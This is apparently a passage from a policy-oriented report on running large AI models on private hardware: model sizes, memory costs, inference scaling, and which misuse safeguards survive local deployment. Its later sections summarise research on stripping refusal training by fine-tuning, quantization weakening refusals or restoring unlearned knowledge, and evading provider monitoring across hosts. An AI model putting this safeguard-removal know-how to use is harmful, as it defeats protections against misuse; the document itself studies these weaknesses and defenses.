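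Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, scores should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models, they rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li goes too far in calling this a refutation of the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues tested mostly reasoning, mathematics and code, and small models may well keep improving at those without knowing more facts. Li also dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the link between size and knowledge look tighter than it is but does not as easily explain the lack of improvement over time.

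A small model can make up for some of this by looking facts up. Li cites research in which models searched a collection of documents to answer questions about obscure subjects that they couldn't answer from memory. An offline copy of an encyclopedia takes up little space compared with the weights. Search works less well when the model knows too little about a subject to recognise what to look for.

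Small differences in reliability at each step become large differences in how often a model completes a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task 0.99^50 ≈ 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes only 36%. Real agents do better because they can notice and undo some mistakes, but a model that is nearly as good on single questions can still be much worse as an agent.

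Ellis's experience fits this. He writes that his local model is valuable and that the workstation card it runs on paid for itself in two or three months, but he still doesn't trust it to work unsupervised. He also points out that SWE-bench Verified consists of Python problems, mostly involving code that runs one step at a time. His company writes distributed systems in Go, where many processes run at once and a fault can involve several of them. This is one developer's account, and he was comparing a small model with the best closed model of the day, not one from a year earlier. It shows that benchmark scores understate the gap on his work, but not that the lag on long tasks is longer than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months.

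The gap matters less when a program can check the result. Each extra attempt by a local model takes time but costs its owner little more than electricity, so the owner can let it try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%. Repeated attempts work for code with good tests, but not for tasks where a failed attempt has consequences or where nobody can tell which answer is right.

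## What keeps frontier models out of reach of consumer hardware

Compression, offloading and better small models reduce the hardware needed for a given capability. But the best models have grown and use more tokens on each task, and memory has become more expensive. Consumer devices can therefore run better models every year and still fall far short of what the best models require.

### Growth in model size

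The table lists some of the leading open-weight models since 2023. The last column again assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 65 billion | 35 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 219 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 362 GB |
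| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 540 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Spring 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 864 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,512 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 407 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | – | 540 GB |

The sizes of *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 come from their developers' descriptions. The size of Mistral's model comes from Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

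Kimi K3 has 43 times as many parameters as LLaMA 65B but uses only 1.6 times as many for each token. The memory requirement has therefore grown much faster than the computation per token. Two 24 GB gaming cards can hold all of LLaMA 65B at 4 bits, but only about 3% of Kimi K3.

Companies can spread the cost of the memory a model needs over many users, but a private user pays for all of it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two Qwen3 models that use 3 to 4 billion parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model, with 30 billion parameters in total, took up about 70 GB on the graphics card, and the dense 4-billion-parameter model took up about 17 GB, including memory that the software reserves for itself in both cases. On 256 school-level maths problems, the larger model got 240 right and the smaller one 237. The extra memory brings almost no benefit on such problems, though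 they are too easy to show what the larger model can do.

Model size hasn't grown steadily. DeepSeek built all its models between V3 and V4 on the V3 design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports Moonshot's argument that open models had stayed near 1 trillion parameters while reasoning methods improved, and that they would eventually reach a limit. Moonshot therefore made Kimi K3 larger and also trained it to reason for longer.

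Z.ai more than doubled the size of its models in February 2026, from 355 billion to 744 billion parameters, according to Business Wire, and has kept them at that size since. It made GLM-5.3 only by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. GLM-5.3 nevertheless scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 is roughly four times as large and had appeared about a month earlier. But even GLM-5.3 needs almost 13 times the memory of a 32 GB gaming card.

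Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models. Anthropic has not confirmed the size of Claude Mythos, but one unofficial estimate from spring 2026 is about 10 trillion parameters, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A model that large would take up 5.4 TB at 4 bits.

### What two used gaming cards can run

In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) describes two years of running models at home. He is an academic who works with sensitive material such as jihadist propaganda, so he wanted a private alternative to services like ChatGPT. In 2024 he paid £1,500 for two used RTX 3090 cards with a combined 48 GB of VRAM.

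By October 2026, the strongest model that ran at a decent speed on the project's hardware was Qwen 3.8 27B, which wrote more than 50 tokens per second. Hegghammer considers it stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and thinks it could probably do 70% of the tasks he gives to agents. He still calls the project "a bit of a failure", because the models in data centres were always much further ahead. The gap widened in late 2025, when using tools became important and many weaker models struggled with it. He also can't always tell beforehand which tasks the local model can do, so he hesitates to use it for anything important and urgent. He mostly gives it long, simple jobs, such as finding formatting errors and broken links in 3,000 files of notes.

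Hegghammer estimates that a private machine able to run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would cost £30,000 to £40,000. That is plausible for GLM-5.3 but looks low for Kimi K3. At late-2026 prices, £40,000 (roughly $50,000) would buy two 512 GB Mac Studios, and Kimi K3 would fit on them only after compression to about 2.5 bits per weight.

He now pays a European company to run large open models for him. The one he uses most costs $0.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Claude Fable. He thinks the large open models trail the best closed ones by only three to six months.

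### Longer runs

Reasoning models usually do better when they write more before answering, and agents do better when they can take more steps. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

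A hundredfold increase in inference computation has the same effect as increasing pre-training computation about 25-fold. Extra inference helps most on tasks that take people a long time and tasks whose answers a program can check. Many methods reach a plateau, after which more inference doesn't help, though Ord notes that developers were quickly finding ways to raise it.

One way to spend more tokens is to let the model try again. For repeated attempts with a reliable check, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, cite this approximation:

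log(success rate) ≈ a × k^b

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants fitted to the results. If a model solves 20% of problems on the first attempt and b is −0.5, it solves about 60% within ten attempts and 85% within a hundred. Ten attempts would solve 89% if every problem were equally hard, but real problems vary in difficulty, so the model soon solves the easy ones and most later attempts go to hard ones.

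A smaller model can also make up for some of its size by generating more tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash does about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks if it can think for longer, but worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Someone without enough memory for the larger model can therefore make up part of the difference by letting the smaller one run for longer.

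That time can be considerable. Suppose an agent uses 100 million tokens on one long task, and a private machine generates 20 tokens per second:

100,000,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

This is an upper bound, because agents mostly reread text, which is much faster than writing it. Suppose 95 million of the tokens are read rather than written, and the machine reads 1,800 tokens per second, about as fast as Wang and colleagues' server with two RTX 5090 cards. Reading then takes about 15 hours and writing about 2.9 days, for a total of about three and a half days. Keeping the KV cache between steps shortens the reading further.

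A cheaper machine can take far longer. The laptop that streams Kimi K3 from disk would need about six and a half years for the same run. A hosting company would charge about $155 for it at GLM-5.2's June 2026 prices. Hegghammer's two cards would need at most 23 days, but they would be running a weaker model that might never finish the task.

Developers are also reducing the computation and memory that long runs need. With a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. It merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then attend only to the most relevant merged entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all of them. DeepSeek presents this as a way to make longer tasks and more reasoning practical. If users then give their agents longer tasks, their hardware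 needs will fall by less.

### What stolen or open weights are worth

Ord argues that using more inference per task could make model weights less valuable to a thief. He considers a future in which pre-training stays near the level of GPT-4 and further progress comes from using, say, 100 times as much inference on each task. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, and anyone who used the model as heavily as people use the leading services would spend far more on inference than on training. Open weights would become less useful and less dangerous for the same reason.

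The assumption about pre-training has not held up well. Ord wrote in early 2025, after reports that larger training runs had brought only modest gains, but developers have since built much larger models. Small models have also improved. If Hegghammer is right that a 27-billion-parameter model now beats every ChatGPT model from before 2025, a copy of today's weights is worth far more than a copy of GPT-4.

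Ord also considers what happens if developers use the extra inference during training instead. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers more directly, and repeat the process with the new model. Anyone who copies the final weights benefits from all that reasoning without having to run it. Ord finds the consequences for AI governance more ambiguous in this case. Distillation from reasoning models already works partly this way. For example, DeepSeek trained small models on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

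The cost of inference also limits some users more than others. A criminal group running a stolen model for thousands of customers would need a data centre, but someone who wanted a single result could spend heavily on that one task. Ord points out that people could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a few important tasks. His argument is therefore more reassuring about large-scale misuse than about small projects by determined people.

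### Memory prices and graphics cards

Consumer VRAM grows slowly. NVIDIA's best gaming card had 24 GB in 2020 (the RTX 3090) and 2022 (the RTX 4090), and 32 GB in 2025 (the RTX 5090), an increase of a third in a little over four years. At this rate, it would take nearly 40 years for one gaming card to hold GLM-5.3 at 4 bits. This is only an illustration, because NVIDIA already sells a workstation card with 96 GB and could put more memory in its gaming cards. But businesses pay much more for cards with large memories, so NVIDIA may have little reason to sell them to gamers for less.

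Buying many old cards could be a workaround. GLM-5.3's weights at 4 bits would fill 17 used RTX 3090s, leaving no room for the KV cache. At the price Hegghammer paid in 2024, the cards would cost about £12,750. But together they can draw about 6 kilowatts, and an ordinary desktop has room for only two or so.

New memory has become much more expensive. Between 2025 and late 2026, the price of an RTX 5090 roughly doubled, and Apple's price per gigabyte for its largest memory upgrade almost quadrupled. Hegghammer paid about £31 per gigabyte of VRAM in 2024. At $5,000, an RTX 5090 costs $156 per gigabyte. The 512 GB Mac Studio costs about $44 per gigabyte, so people who want to run very large models at home often choose it.

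Data centres are probably a major cause of the memory shortage, because they buy from the same few manufacturers that supply makers of PCs and graphics cards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. It also cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If that continues, data centres will keep outbidding private buyers. New memory factories could eventually bring prices down again, so the shortage may only delay the spread of local inference.

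### Access and performance effects

Efficiency gains help the richest developers as well as everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of what follows from this. The money someone invests buys a certain amount of computation, and that computation yields a certain performance:

computation = f_h(investment)

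performance = f_a(computation)

The function f_h describes how much computation hardware provides per dollar, and f_a describes how well training methods use that computation. Both improve over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment buys better performance.

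If a dangerous capability requires a certain level of performance, a large developer reaches that level first, a smaller company later, and eventually an individual. By then, the large developer has newer capabilities that nobody else has. The leaders' advantage grows further if they also raise their spending. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

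Pilz and colleagues' model covers training, and they point out that published weights let others skip the cost of training. People who download GLM-5.3 pay only to run it. The access effect still applies to the cost of running a model, because compression and better small models let cheaper machines reach a given performance. The performance effect applies too, since a richer user can run a larger model, run it for longer, and run more copies.

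Memory limits make the access effect less gradual for inference than for training. A developer with a small budget can train a somewhat weaker model, but a user whose card has too little memory for a model can't run it at a useful speed. When a good enough model with 27 billion parameters appears, everyone with a 24 GB card gains access at once, while a 753-billion-parameter model with the same abilities would be too large for their cards. Pilz and colleagues also assume that a dollar always buys more computation as time passes, but in 2026 it bought less for people buying gaming cards and large-memory desktops.

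### The "meek models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage eventually shrinks even if they keep spending more. They call a model "meek" if someone trains or runs it on a limited budget. Their argument starts from a standard formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the computation used in training, and 1.7 is the error that remains however large C becomes. Gundlach and colleagues assume that all developers benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and training methods that improve 2.8-fold. A frontier developer also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective computation grows 14-fold a year, compared with 3.9-fold for a developer with a constant budget.

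Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error that training can remove by about 30%. The frontier developer makes faster progress at first but soon has little left to gain, and the other developer catches up. If both start at the same point, the gap in error peaks after a little over three years, at 24% of the removable error they started with. It falls to 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. These dates depend heavily on the formula for how quickly error falls. Using an older estimate, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

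They apply the same reasoning to a user with a fixed budget for running models. They assume that the effective size of model this user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest price decline among Epoch AI's earlier estimates. In their formulas, a model nine times as large corresponds to 81 times as much training computation, so the user soon catches up with the frontier.

This argument is reasonable for people who rent hardware but weaker for people who own a gaming card, because Gundlach and colleagues' model includes price but not memory, and falling prices in data centres don't add memory to a card. There is some sign of this difference in their data. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best quickly caught up with the best models overall. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, although they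 call these data inconclusive.

Error in predicting text may also be the wrong measure. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who made the original argument, showed in 2026 that whether models converge depends on the measure used. If a score has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap always disappears in the long run, provided the smaller developer's effective computation keeps growing exponentially. If the score has no limit, the gap disappears only when the score grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective computation, which is extremely slow.

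The same ability can look different on the two kinds of measure. Suppose every step of a task has to succeed, and each fails independently with probability ε. The longest task that a model completes with probability q then has about this many steps:

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

A model that fails 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Cutting the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. Users who need long, unsupervised work may therefore keep paying for the largest models, while users with short questions may stop noticing the difference between those models and smaller ones.

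Recent measurements don't yet show clearly whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months. But it also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which would mean that open models are catching up. Both studies include models far too large for consumer devices.

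For some kinds of misuse, the leaders' advantage hardly matters. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability. Once a model can do that, further improvement may add little harm, and a small budget will eventually buy the same ability. Other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can reach, how quickly, and whether the attacker can adapt faster than the defenders. For those harms, people with more computing power could keep an advantage indefinitely.

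## Which safeguards survive when a model runs on private hardware

A company that runs a model for other people can monitor how they use it and block their access. Nobody does this for a model on a private machine. The only safeguards left are the ones built into the weights, and most of those are easy to remove. Any technique that lets people move a model from a company's servers to their own hardware therefore also removes the company's checks on how they use it, even if the technique's inventors only wanted to save memory.

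### What a provider can do while it runs the model

A provider receives every request and produces every answer on machines it controls. This gives it six main ways to limit misuse:

- **Classifying text.** A separate, usually smaller model scores requests and answers, and the service blocks the ones that look dangerous or passes them to a human reviewer.
- **Linking activity.** Twenty requests that look harmless one at a time may turn out to be preparation for an attack when they come from the same account.
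- **Checking identity.** OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.
- **Banning users** who break the rules.
- **Patching weaknesses**, which protects every user at once.
- **Withdrawing the model**, or replacing it with an older version.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and that the company could not recall.

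Provider-side monitoring has gaps. Classifiers miss some misuse, banned users can open new accounts, and someone can split a task between several companies so that none of them sees all of it. It's also hard to say how much misuse monitoring prevents, because a provider can count only the cases it notices.

### Who controls what in each setting

The table compares three settings: a closed model on its developer's service, an open-weight model on another company's service, and an open-weight model on hardware the user owns.

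| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Outside host | Private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying requests and answers | Yes | If the host chooses to | Only if the user leaves it on |
| Linking activity across an account | Yes | Within that host only | No |
| Checking identity | Yes | If the host chooses to | No |
| Banning users | Yes | Yes, but they can go to another host | No |
| Patching weaknesses | Yes, for everyone | On that host's copy | Only if the user installs the patch |
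| Withdrawing the model | Yes | From that host only | No |
| Refusal training | Works, though not perfectly | Works unless someone has altered the model | The user can remove it |
| Filtered training data | The model lacks the knowledge | The model lacks the knowledge | The user can teach the model or give it documents |

An outside host has almost the same powers as a developer but less reason to use them. Its reputation depends less on the model, and strict checks may send customers elsewhere. Nine companies were offering GLM-5.2 the day after Z.ai released the weights, so a customer banned by one could try eight others. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and researchers, says hosting services are an often overlooked part of the open-model business and could help prevent harm. There seem to be no good figures on how many hosts classify requests or verify customers.

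Renting a bare machine from a cloud company falls between the last two columns. The cloud company knows who pays and how much hardware they use, and it can close their accounts. But the customer installs the model and the software, so the company usually doesn't see the prompts or outputs. In most cases, it therefore can't tell whether someone is using the model to study chemistry or to plan a poisoning.

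Outsiders can learn very little about models on private machines. TechInformed describes a study in which researchers scanned the internet for open models that people were running themselves. About 30% of the machines they found were in China and just over 20% in the United States, and the researchers often couldn't work out who was responsible for a machine. Such a scan finds only machines that accept connections from the internet, and a laptop running a model for its owner doesn't need to accept them.

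### Hosts and cloud companies as the last checkpoint

Open release ends the developer's control, but it doesn't immediately put a large model on private machines. A desktop that can hold GLM-5.3 costs over $22,000, so most people who want to use it will pay a company to host the model or rent them a server, and that company can still check who they are.

The US Department of Commerce proposed customer checks of this kind in January 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and parts of President Biden's later order on AI. American cloud companies and their resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, they would collect, at a minimum,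 names, addresses, payment information, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have to look into a customer's foreign owners, including anyone who owns at least 25% of it.

That proposal would do little about the misuse of open models, because it covers only foreign customers. Later proposals in Congress also focus on foreign customers, and on those who train models. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a rival country from training a frontier model on American machines, which takes thousands of cards for months. But running GLM-5.3 takes only one ordinary server for as long as the customer needs it, and such an order doesn't stand out. To catch it, checks would have to cover small rentals and domestic customers, and other countries would need similar rules, since customers can rent from abroad.

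noze reports that Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a company that sells access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition doesn't apply to products that have the model built in, or to services that pass requests on to another host. It therefore affects only a few very large cloud companies, so smaller hosts and private users face no review.

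More efficient inference weakens even a well-designed system of customer checks, because it lets people run capable models on their own machines. On Epoch AI's benchmarks, models that run on gaming cards are roughly 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, checks by hosts and cloud companies could delay wide, unmonitored access to a new capability for about that long, or longer if the capability depends on a lot of stored knowledge or on long agent runs. The checks wouldn't stop someone willing to spend $22,000 on hardware from running a model as soon as its weights are released.

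In 2026, larger models and more expensive memory have partly reversed this trend. Hosts and cloud companies probably see a larger share of the use of the best open models now than they would have in 2023. If governments want to use these companies as a point of control, it will be more effective while memory is scarce.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so every copy starts with it. But the user of a private copy can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps are usually enough to undo both refusal training and attempts to make a finished model forget a topic. Some methods are designed to resist this. Their inventors often claim that they withstand thousands of examples,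 but in other researchers' tests, the best last only several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals by accident.

Most users don't have to remove safeguards themselves. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. One person with the right skills can alter a model and share it with everybody, and others can then quantize the altered version for smaller machines. Estimates of the cost of removing a safeguard therefore apply only to the first person, since everyone else can download the result.

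The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on hacking tasks and found that their safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but not consistently enough to prevent the tests, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. NIST reports that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed.

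Developers have done little to make safeguards harder to remove. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the open weights of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning.

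### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing dangerous information from the training data could be a safeguard, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. To test whether this works, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the text, and others on a version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

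The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words from a list of technical terms. If it found at least two, a small classifier judged whether the document was about the dangerous topics. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the main training text.

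O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

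The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the removed topics for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect on them, but it quickly defeated the best of the alternative safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

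Ten thousand steps take too little computing to offer much protection. The whole run took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards and used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the amount used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They place more hope in the difficulty of finding the text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. But only one group would have to assemble it, because that group could then share the retrained model.

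A simpler way around filtering is to supply the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the defences held when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on how well a model trained on filtered data can use documents. Someone who already has the right passage may not need a model's help with it. Human experts are better than novices at finding and combining technical sources, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models on complicated tasks. If models trained on filtered data are bad at finding and combining sources, filtering is a much stronger safeguard than the prompt experiment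 suggests.

Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. It seems to work for precise scientific facts that appear in relatively few documents, but less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Hacking is difficult to filter because finding and fixing security flaws requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also cite a test of gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, so the way a developer filters matters.

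The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not very capable, and O'Brien and colleagues note that their attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker might recover. Some evidence suggests that filtering holds up better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more useful material, and the method became more effective as models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trained models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters on protein data that excluded viral proteins. The models were worse at viral proteins but not at others, and restoring the lost ability took more resources in the larger models.

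### Training a model to stay ignorant

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used the removed documents to push the model away from the topic during training. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce the error in predicting text. In their method, after every 50 ordinary steps, one step changes the weights to increase the error on medical text. In simplified form:

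ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × ∇L(remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L(medical text)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the prediction error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, η for the size of an ordinary step, and c for the strength of the suppression. The value of c was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted that kind of text as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows how many tokens this took for their smallest and largest models.

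| Method | 113 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering single tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the knowledge about 3 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did in the smallest model, and 20 times as hard in the largest. The side effects were fairly small. The largest model became slightly worse at general text and somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

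Two million tokens is only about twenty books' worth of text, which is easy to find for medicine. The result is promising mainly because resistance grew with model size, but nobody knows whether that continues in models hundreds of times larger. The figures also aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer specific questions.

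Both methods have to start before or during the main training run. They can't protect models that are already public, and a developer has to decide early which knowledge to leave out.

### How quantization affects refusals

Most people who run a model at home use a quantized copy, which usually isn't the version the developer tested for safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, the share of harmful requests refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while writing quality stayed the same or improved, so checking quality alone would have missed the drop.

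The damage depended heavily on the format. The table counts the copies in which refusals fell by at least 10 points while quality held. The first six rows are llama.cpp formats, and the AWQ and GPTQ copies had 4 bits per weight. The last column gives the largest change in the refusal rate in either direction, as judged by another AI model. This measure differs slightly from the one behind the 12-to-68-point range.

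| Format | Copies tested | Refusals fell, quality held | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 6 bits | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The 4-bit llama.cpp format, which is very popular for local inference, barely changed refusals in any of the six models. AWQ and GPTQ copies of about the same size preserved refusals much less well. Their quality depends on the sample text and settings used to make them, so other AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same models might behave differently.

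Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 prompts written to get around refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were similarly worded, so the extra refusals didn't reflect better judgement. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often at 4 bits, but only in a test that pushed the model hard towards complying. Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly in either test, and neither did the 8-bit copies of any model.

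Kaya then altered the weights by the same amount as 4-bit rounding, but in random patterns. On average, these changes had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing the real rounding errors, so that weights rounded up went down instead, reversed the effect on refusals. The effect therefore comes from the pattern of rounding errors, so two files of the same size can behave differently. As in Kadadekar's tests, the popular 4-bit llama.cpp format made no clear difference.

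Quantization can leave ordinary users with a model that has weaker safeguards than the one the developer tested. It also affects companies that build products on quantized copies. Both groups can check for this by testing the copy they use. Someone planning serious misuse has little reason to care, since they can already download a copy without refusals.

### How quantization can restore removed knowledge

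Unlearning trains a finished model to forget something, such as a copyrighted book or a dangerous subject. It is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered text. But *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported a case in which a model retained 13% of its knowledge of a set of books after unlearning, and quantizing the model brought that back up to about 89%.

Quantization can undo unlearning because unlearning changes each weight only slightly. Suppose a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.11, and the nearest values allowed at 4 bits are 0.10 and 0.15. Both versions round to 0.10, so the quantized weight is the same as if the unlearning had never happened. The developer can't just make larger changes, because those would damage the model's other abilities.

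Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, found the same problem with news articles. Across several unlearning methods, models kept about 13% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. Their remedy imitates rounding during unlearning so that the forgetting survives quantization, and it changes only the layers that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. With one method, the score on the forgotten articles rose from 28.9 to 50.1 after ordinary 4-bit quantization, but was 28.3 with the remedy. The remedy also removed much useful knowledge, lowering the score on articles the model was supposed to remember from 47.7 to 32.8.

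Some newer unlearning methods seem to withstand quantization better. *KUDA* (2026) describes one whose effects mostly survived at 8 and 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, though the 4-bit models performed somewhat worse overall. A developer who relies on unlearning could therefore avoid the problem by choosing a suitable method and testing quantized copies before release.

The return of removed knowledge is more worrying than weakened refusals because anyone who rounds a model's weights to fit it on a gaming graphics card may cause it by accident. Filtering the training data should be much less vulnerable, since a model that was never trained on the material has no earlier version containing it for the rounding to restore.

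### The staged release of GLM-5.3

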